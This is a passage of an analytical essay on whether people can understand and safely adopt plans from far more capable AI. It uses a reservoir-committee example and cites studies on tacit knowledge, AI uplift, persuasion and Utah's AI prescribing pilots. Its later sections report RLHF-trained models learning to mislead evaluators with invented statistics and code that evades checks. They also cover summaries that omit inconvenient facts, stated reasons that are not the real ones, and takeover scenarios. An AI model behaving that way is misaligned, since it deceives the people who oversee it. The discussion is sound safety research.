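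The assumption of equal predictions is the most doubtful one for a far more capable system, because people would consult such a system to predict things they cannot. The physician of 1800 had no latent that explained why two patients who shared a well caught the same disease, so the theorem would not have guaranteed him a translation of "bacteria".

The theorem also does not limit how long a translation can be, and some useful facts are not redundant. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice depended on where one pawn stood, and nothing else on the board indicated that pawn's position.

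The theorem gives the water committee some reason to hope it can learn that a lake settles into layers, since thermometers at either end of the reservoir would each show the layers independently. It gives much less reason for hope about the maize if each fact behind the choice of valley shows up in only one place.

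## Understanding a plan and being able to carry it out

Even if the teaching succeeds and every member of the water committee understands why the reservoir plan should work, they may still be unable to carry it out. Conversely, a crew might run the compressors well for years without anyone on it knowing why the air matters.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Ryle argues that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. He imagines a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The bad player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

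Ryle argues that telling the bad player when each maxim applies might not be enough, because he could misapply that fact too. If applying one fact well always required knowing another, nobody could ever begin. Ryle borrows a puzzle from Lewis Carroll to make the same point about reasoning. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More statements of this kind will never help, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw the conclusion. If Ryle is right, even following an explanation takes some know-how.

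Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reply that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On this view, a woman knows how to swim if there is some way of swimming that she knows is a way for her to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes how such a view can avoid Ryle's regress, since people often use facts without stopping to consider them. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically, although she knows that turning it will open the door.

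An obvious objection to this view is that a beginner could know the relevant fact about swimming and still drown. Her instructor might point to someone in the pool and tell her, truthfully, that this is a way she could swim too, but she still couldn't do it. Defenders often answer that she has to know the fact in a distinctively practical way. Critics find this obscure, and John Koethe suspects that it reintroduces know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese tries to make the idea more definite by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the machine can already perform. Someone who knows how to swim in this practical way would represent swimming as a combination of movements she can already make.

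Both sides agree that the beginner can't swim yet, so the committee doesn't need to settle the dispute. Pavese's comparison is still useful to the committee because it suggests that the same instructions can be complete for one crew and useless to another. "Keep the deep water oxygenated" might be all an experienced operator needs to hear. Know-how may not be enough either. A ski instructor can know how to do a difficult stunt, and teach it to others, without being able to do it herself.

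### A laser that nobody could build from papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which used gas at atmospheric pressure. Other laboratories had struggled to get past half that pressure, because an electric current passing through dense gas tends to collapse into a spark. The Canadians avoided this by using pulses too short for a spark to form. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is a sociological study of how seven British laboratories tried to build their own. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

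Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had recruited someone from one. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

Collins later told Physics Today about one cause of failure. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode too long, so its inductance, which opposes changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

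Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise. A British group found it impossible to machine. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

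This case only partly supports the idea that some knowledge cannot be written down, though people often cite it as evidence. Anyone can write "keep this lead short" once they know it matters. The laser's developers often didn't know which details mattered, and one researcher told Collins, "I have four theories", all of which contradicted each other. Rivalry also played a part. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always shows that you have done something but never gives others enough information to do it themselves. Collins accepts that someone might yet build the laser from papers alone.

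A far more capable system that was trying to help could therefore write a much better manual than the Canadians did. It would need to know which details mattered and what readers would do if it left them out, such as putting the capacitor on the bench.

Some skills may take a long time to pass on. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire loses energy. Western scientists tried for years to repeat them and succeeded only in 1999, about two decades after the original work. Collins thinks a failure to pass on tacit knowledge caused at least part of the delay. An editorial in *Nature* gives the greasing of a thread used in the experiment as an example.

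### Novices with a language model

Unlike a journal article, a language model can answer questions as they arise, so it might supply some of what written instructions leave out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked on five biology tasks without human guidance over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the latest models from three companies, and 76 could use only the internet. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

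Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

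The models' mistakes make this weaker evidence than it seems that practical skill was the obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models frequently gave participants wrong advice. Newer models are more accurate, so the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with today's systems, and a worse guide to what they could do with far more capable ones.

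The results are very different on tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models did much better than novices without them, and that models working alone often did better still.

### Money, equipment, time and other people

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, and they caution that the results don't show whether novices could set one up. Most plans require people to find their own equipment. Yudkowsky's medieval builder could learn the physics of an air conditioner and still be unable to make one, because he would need tubing that doesn't leak under pressure, insulated wire for the motor, a suitable fluid and a supply of electricity. These depend on trades that did not exist in his time, and he could not have created all of them in one lifetime even with a king's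 money. More explanation would not remove this obstacle, though a good planner might suggest a different way to cool the house.

The committee faces more ordinary obstacles. If the compressors take a year to arrive, the authority will miss the first summer no matter how well its members understand the plan.

Plans that depend on many people can also fail when everyone knows what to do. Suppose 60 farms have to stop growing maize, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping to the agreement. If a single farm's maize could ruin the plan, all 60 would have to comply, and the chance of that is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent, even after the authority had overcome any political opposition. A planner that understood this would look for a plan that still worked if a few farms dropped out.

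### Practices whose purpose their users cannot state

People can also succeed at things they don't understand. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root that can release cyanide when eaten. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then separate the liquid from the solids. They boil the liquid before drinking it and leave the solids for two days before baking them.

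Boiling cassava roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but enough cyanide could remain to harm people over many years. A cook who only boiled the roots would save hours of work, notice nothing wrong, and mistakenly conclude that the food was safe. Henrich argues that people are often safer following such a tradition than relying on their own reasoning, even if nobody can say what each step is for. The Portuguese took cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods for preparing it, and cyanide poisoning from cassava is still a health problem in parts of the continent.

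The Tukanoans may well know that the raw root is dangerous, and nobody recorded how their method developed. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether people can improve a device without understanding it better. The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long and had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. Two things affect the wheel's speed. It spins up faster if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is in the right place.

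The researchers put 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and all but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their results. The average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. To test their understanding, the researchers also showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which of each pair would be faster. The average score did not improve, at 4.6 out of ten for the first students and about 4.5 for the fifth.

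In another 14 chains, each student could also write a theory of how the wheel worked for the next student to read. These wheels improved at about the same rate, and the students' understanding barely changed. Students who received a theory about the distance of the weights from the axle did better on questions about that but worse on questions about the centre of mass. They also tried mostly balanced wheels, so they had little chance to discover what the theory left out.

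Only six of the 56 students who received a theory got one that covered both factors, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a complete and correct explanation would affect people. But it suggests that a partial explanation may draw attention away from what it leaves out. If the system tells the reservoir crew only about warm and cold layers, the crew may pay less attention to what is washing in from the fields.

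Improvement without understanding also depends on many attempts with visible results. Derex's students saw how fast each wheel was right after testing it, whereas the water authority would get only one result a year, after each summer. A crew that inherited a working routine also would not know which parts it could safely change if a compressor broke or the climate warmed.

### Programmers who used an assistant

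Software developers can now produce working programs that they don't fully understand. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the tasks.

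The programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz (about 15 per cent of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 per cent). They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone who used it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people working without it ran out of time. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

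How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The four programmers who let it write everything were the fastest group, taking 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own methods, the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

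Other experiments show that assistance does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single study session greatly improved students' test scores, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. Some of the benefit remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares trials with conflicting results and describes a similar pattern in several of them. People who asked for explanations or hints tended to keep what they had learned, while those who asked for finished answers did not. Here too, people had usually chosen how to use the AI.

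*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work and have very different skills. An employer may not be able to tell them apart from the work alone, but tests without AI could help.

### When the planner makes the work easier

A far more capable planner could make its plan easier to carry out by breaking it into simpler steps. It could learn what the reservoir crew can already do and write instructions that use only those skills, much as Pavese's programs use only operations a machine can perform. It might also find a simple substitute that works well enough, like the banister rail. The crew could then succeed with very little understanding. But the planner would have to anticipate what might go wrong, and a crew that had only ever followed simple instructions would be badly prepared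 for anything they didn't cover.

The system could instead do the work itself. At present this is harder than planning, at least in laboratories. *LabVLA* (2026), a study of AI control of laboratory robots, observes that AI can already plan experiments but that a person still has to pick up the pipette and watch for the colour change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that automated laboratories can run limited experiments but cannot yet do general scientific work unattended.

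But this is changing. In *LabApprentice* (2026), an AI agent wrote and ran programs that controlled laboratory robots in five tasks. The kinds of operation used in these tasks make up 63 per cent of those in a collection of 279 biochemistry protocols. After each run, the agent stored what it had learned for later runs. A technician would have learned some of those lessons by doing the work in person.

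If a system ran the reservoir in this way, the committee would lose some of its best chances to learn whether the plan was working. A crew that lowered the water each March might hear from a farmer that a well had run dry. A system that opened the valves by remote control might never receive that complaint, or might leave it out of its reports because nobody had asked about wells. The committee would still see whether algae appeared in summer, but it would know less about why, or about the plan's other effects.

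People would also get less practice. According to the Nature editorial, security analysts have suggested that countries are losing the know-how to make nuclear weapons because they no longer test them. The committee might not notice a similar loss among its own staff while the system was working well. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did worse later without AI than their performance with it had suggested.

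The committee could keep some of the work for people. It could install its own thermometers, send staff to talk to farmers, and have the crew run the compressors without help for a few weeks each year. LabApprentice records a claim, an instrument reading and a verdict for each step of an experiment, and staff could check similar records against their own measurements. All this would cost money, and the crew would probably make mistakes that the system would have avoided. But some of those mistakes would teach the crew how the reservoir behaves, and making them in a mild summer would be safer than making them during the first emergency without the system.

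## Whether an explanation informs people or only persuades them

The committee has to choose the reservoir plan before a crew can carry it out, and it will base that choice largely on an explanation the system wrote. In 2012 several writers debated whether an advanced AI would be safe if it only explained its plans and left the choice to people.

### A system that only displays plans

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which displays a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. His argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, compares two kinds of program. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P. An "agent" then carries out A, while a "tool" summarises the calculation, including what A would probably cause along the way and which other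 actions scored well. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its user, because neither of its steps is an instruction to increase P in the world.

Yudkowsky, whose organisation Karnofsky was criticising, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that producing the summary is itself a hard problem. If Deep Blue advises someone to move a pawn and they ask why, the full answer is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. People who don't want to take such advice on faith might ask for plans they can understand, but then a programmer has to specify what counts as a good explanation. A system that aims only at good results might tell people something false because believing it would lead them to act in ways the system scores highly.

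Aiming only at accurate predictions can also go wrong. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will certainly die soon, and he ends his life in despair. His death makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong concluded in *Tools versus agents* that "the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem". An effective plan for a large aim would probably be a long list of instructions, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician and running a certain algorithm. People would depend on the summary to understand what the instructions would achieve together. If the programmers define a good summary as one that people in the future would agree was good, the top-ranked plan might be to kill all humans, summarised as "cure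 all humans", since nobody would be left to disagree. It might also be to take over the world and rewire people's minds until they agree.

A less dramatic version could easily affect the water committee. A system that had learned which summaries committees approve might put the clean water and the low cost on the first page and leave out the wells further down the valley, without writing a single false sentence.

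Armstrong adds that people could not solve the problem by comparing several summaries and choosing the best, because they would not know what the summaries described. They could train the system on small problems whose answers they knew, and spot-check its work, but he doubts that this would guarantee accuracy for plans that affect the whole future.

Some readers of Armstrong's post objected that he was assuming a system whose reasoning nobody could inspect. Another reader pointed out that a system asked to list the highest-scoring plans isn't trying to get any of them adopted. This is a good reply to Armstrong's more extreme examples, but it is less reassuring if developers trained the system on people's approval, a common way to train chatbots.

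Misleading summaries would be less dangerous if people could tell whether they had understood a plan. Each member of the committee could then vote against a plan she did not understand. That safeguard depends on whether feeling that one understands is a reliable sign of understanding.

### The feeling of understanding

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a simple test that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil devised to check whether people understand things as well as they think they do. They asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Psychologists call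 this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and they have found it in experts as well as novices.

People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This is a problem for the committee, because the reasons for a plan are mostly claims about mechanisms. People may overestimate in this way because they confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* observes that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker usually wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A committee member who knows the pumping schedule by heart could similarly mistake that for knowing how the plan works.

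AI explanations can increase people's confidence without improving their judgement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied how 301 people responded to different styles of explanation from language models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 students and recent graduates each use one of four versions of a chatbot to learn an academic concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins. People with an ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but their written answers averaged only 1.90 out of 3. People with a version designed around self-explanation rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored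 higher, at 2.36.

There were only about 21 people in each group, and the differences in marks for the concept could be due to chance. The evidence from the puzzle is stronger. People whose chatbot guided them with hints did significantly better on it than the ordinary chatbot group, which averaged 1.40 marks out of 4.

The feeling of understanding is not always misleading. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested four kinds of support for people using AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The people who read explanations written by a language model had the strongest sense of understanding and gave the most accurate answers. They agreed with the AI 89.2 per cent of the time when it was right, but recovered from only 47.5 per cent of its mistakes.

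These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly a reader's agreement indicates that advice is right. Suppose the advice is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that everyone who failed to recover from a mistake had accepted the AI's answer. When a reader agrees with the advice, the chance that it is right is then 0.892 / (0.892 + 0.525), or about 63 per cent. That is not much better than the 50 per cent it would be if readers were equally likely to accept right and wrong advice, in which case their agreement would be no evidence at all.

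Even a mistaken feeling of understanding can affect what people decide, because trust tends to rise with it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.351 points and their trust by 0.255 points. The people who gained most in felt understanding also tended to gain most in trust, and the rise in felt understanding statistically accounts for nearly all of the rise in trust, about 0.24 points (0.351 × 0.682). An explanation that merely makes the committee feel well informed might therefore win its trust.

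### Training on approval

Many developers train language models using people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, the model may learn to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it.

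In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

The researchers trained one reading model on judgements of similar arguments and another on general ratings of chatbots. They had too few human ratings for the programming task, so they rewarded the model when a program passed its two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people usually made.

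| Training | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after | Wrong answers they accepted before | Wrong answers they accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. After the first kind of training, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

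Before training, a model might defend one answer at first and the other by the end, which exposed its error. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own test cases, and its faulty programs often passed them all. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector on their models, and it did little better than guessing, although it had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

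These models were small, and the evaluators worked quickly. With a week, they might have found many more of the mistakes. Models rewarded for correct answers misled people much less often, so the problem came from what the training rewarded. The developers of a planning system could avoid some of this problem by rewarding plans that worked in trials instead of plans that committees liked.

### Facts as a means of persuasion

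Later experiments found a similar problem in political conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

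The researchers told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Giving plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Differences in the number of checkable claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the experiment's conditions.

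About 81 per cent of the 466,769 claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In another condition, a second model picked the replies it predicted would change people's minds most. Among open models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

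The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many factual claims quickly runs out of accurate ones.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Although the debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Many of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said in their place, but they did not improve significantly.

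The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Explaining this result doesn't require the kind of undiscovered weakness in the human brain that Yudkowsky worries about.

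Listeners were very bad at noticing false claims. The proportion of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. So, at least in short political conversations, people's feeling that they have learned something is a poor guide to whether they have.

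When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This later decline would not help a committee that voted the same week and signed contracts with the farmers.

It is unclear how much more persuasive a far more capable system would be. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models with greater general ability were much better at changing people's minds. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing used for a model's initial training raised persuasiveness by only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The findings are compatible because a model's ability depends on its later training as well as its size.

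### Persuasion by good reasons

People also ordinarily come to understand things by being persuaded. Students who doubt that continents move usually change their minds because a teacher shows them matching fossils and coastlines, and they understand more afterwards. An explanation that never changed anyone's mind would be useless to the committee.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence withstands their scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, the researchers found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could use manipulative tactics when told to, and could change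 what people believed and did. But how often it used these tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so counting the manipulative tactics in an explanation is an unreliable way to measure its influence.

Much of the persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments looks rational by this definition, since the models mostly gave facts and most of the facts were true. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such conversations could leave people better informed, if the claims are more accurate than what people would otherwise have heard and people can absorb so many of them. But rational persuasion requires scrutiny, and these listeners could not tell the true claims from the false ones, so they were lucky when a claim they accepted was true.

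Even true reasons may leave people unable to answer Grimm's "what if" questions, such as whether barley would cause the same problem as maize.

Listeners may learn more if they do some of the explaining. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) gave people a comprehension test after they had discussed a topic with a language model. Those who explained more themselves during the conversation tended to score higher. The correlation was weak, at 0.16, and people who understood more may have had more to say.

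### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation may be convincing and accurate but still hide why the system chose a plan. A faithful explanation, one that gives the system's real reasons, would help people notice when the system was pursuing a goal they had not asked for.

The committee could test whether the system's explanation is faithful by changing one detail of its request. Suppose it asks for a plan twice, and mentions only the second time that the chairman owns land in one of the valleys. If only the second plan spares his valley, and the system justifies that choice entirely with hydrology, the hydrology was probably not the real reason. The committee would have to repeat the test many times, because a system may give different answers to the same question by chance.

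Models have become better at describing how they make decisions. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' knowledge of their own thinking, reports that GPT-5 can do this about as well as people, while the earlier GPT-4o could not. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so newer ones may be better. But matching people is a modest achievement, because people often cannot say why they chose one house or job over another.

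The same survey describes less encouraging work by Prasad and Nguyen, who studied models in debates and other long exchanges. The models grew more certain as the exchanges went on, and opposing sides expressed confidence levels that could not both be justified. Prasad and Nguyen also found that a model's private reasoning could differ from its public statements.

Faithfulness would solve only part of Armstrong's problem. A system could honestly report every consideration behind the reservoir plan but omit the wells because it had not considered them.

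### Tests that separate understanding from conviction

The committee can learn more about its members' understanding by giving them a task than by asking how well they understand. The easiest test is Rozenblit and Keil's. Before voting, each member could write down why the compressors have to run and what would happen if they stopped in May. This might reduce false confidence, but it would not reveal an error in the explanation itself, because a member could repeat a false account fluently.

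A test that asks people to predict new cases is harder to pass by repeating the explanation. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read supposedly understandable explanations of an AI system's decisions. They felt they understood the system but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

For the reservoir, the authority could hold back its records of ten past summers and ask members to predict from the spring conditions whether algae appeared. Someone guessing at random between two equally likely outcomes would get eight or more right only about 5 per cent of the time. A high score would suggest that the member had learned something about algae, but it would not show whether they had learned anything about wells. The authority should also give the test to people who have not read the explanation, in case common sense is enough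 to pass.

Another test is to plant errors. A hydrologist could alter ten passages in a copy of the explanation, perhaps by reversing the direction of a flow or changing a month, and ask the other members to find the mistakes. Suppose they find six of the ten, along with three genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the explanation probably had about five of them (3 / 0.6), so about two have not been found.

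That assumption may greatly overestimate the readers. People can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, and a system trained on approval may avoid exactly those. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's programs contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for but were no more likely to be correct. A low score would still be a clear warning. An explanation's form may also affect how many errors people find. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues in which people spotted flaws in reasoning more easily when an AI framed its explanations as questions.

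Members could also hear the best case against the plan. Those who understand the plan should be able to say which objections matter and what evidence would settle them, while those who are only persuaded may side with whoever spoke last. The opposing case should come from a system of similar ability, as in debate protocols, because AI can out-argue world-champion debaters and asking the accountant to oppose it would not be a fair test. Both sides should have the same limits on length and speed.

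A strong opponent might talk the committee out of a good plan, so the authority would first need to test the procedure on old plans whose results it knows but the members do not. If hearing both sides helps members pick the plans that worked, their verdict on the new one deserves more weight. If it only makes them more confident, the authority should give them more time with the evidence, or run a trial in a small lake, before they vote.

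## How institutions adopt or reject plans

Some members of the water committee will probably fail these tests, but the authority may adopt the plan anyway. Institutions regularly adopt plans that most of the people voting for them do not understand. They also reject or delay plans that experts understand well.

### Trusting people who hold the evidence

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen the studies. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this is often rational. Suppose A has evidence for a claim. B doesn't have the evidence and might not be able to follow it, but has good reasons to think that A has it. B can then reasonably believe the claim too. If B insisted on working everything out alone, most of B's beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

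Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment and collecting the data each took about 50 person-years. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 useful events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the team knew the result and no single member did.

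Each piece of the physicists' evidence was still held by some person. Hardwig says a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and for the reservoir plan, the system might be the only one that has it. He also thinks bias matters less among experts, because their peers can test their arguments and will catch biased ones. The system's only peers might be other systems, perhaps with the same training and blind spots.

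Some philosophers object to Hardwig's claim that B has no evidence, since a good reason to trust an expert is itself evidence for what the expert believes. That seems right to me, so we can ask how strong such evidence is. A medical licence is fairly strong evidence about a doctor, because people who pass hard exams can nearly always do the easier things the exams leave out, but a machine that passes them may not be able to. Replication helps if the second team is independent, though Hardwig notes that scientists seldom repeat an experiment unless it is important and something looks wrong. Liability gives whoever understands the plan a reason to be careful, provided they could pay for the damage. An institution can also deliberately build a track record for a system by trusting it with a little at a time.

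### Prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system made by Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

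The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* differs on some details. In its account, two physicians approve each early prescription, and the last stage has monthly audits of at least 10 per cent of cases. To advance, a system must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and never miss a condition, such as pregnancy, that should make it stop.

None of this requires anyone to understand how the system gets from a photograph of a face to a choice of cream. The physicians understand acne, and the system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, so the pilot doesn't test trust in plans that are beyond human experts. But it shows how a regulator can gradually move from judging each decision to trusting the system that makes them.

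A sample of cases can justify only limited confidence in the system. If it makes no serious mistakes with 100 patients, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be about 3 per cent, since a system with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of making none. After 500 patients without one, the rate could still be 0.6 per cent. Audits of one case in ten would miss most individual mistakes, and the system would have to make 22 before the auditors had a 90 per cent chance of seeing any of them. That may be acceptable for low-risk treatments such as acne cream.

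Agreement with physicians is also a strange standard for a system that might be better than they are. Suppose physicians make the right choice between two treatments 95 per cent of the time and the system does so 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They will agree in 94.1 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01), so the system will fail a test that requires 95 per cent agreement. A less accurate system that copied the physicians' mistakes would pass. The problem grows as the threshold rises. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98 per cent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000.

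Results from another company, Doctronic, suggest that physicians do not agree with one another that often. Its system renews existing prescriptions, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician to review a proposed renewal agreed with it 91 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, that physician asked for more information, but a second physician usually thought the request unnecessary. A regulator could address this by having a panel settle disagreements, or by measuring whether patients got better.

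Having medical knowledge did not mean having the right to decide. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), replying that other clinicians had reviewed the pilot, a physician was still approving every renewal, and the board's role was advisory. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

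### When a track record stops being evidence

Utah originally let Doctronic's system move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. The company's list had 191 drugs, so that averaged little more than one prescription per drug. The state now requires 250 for each group of drugs. The change is sensible because success with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence that the system can handle antidepressants.

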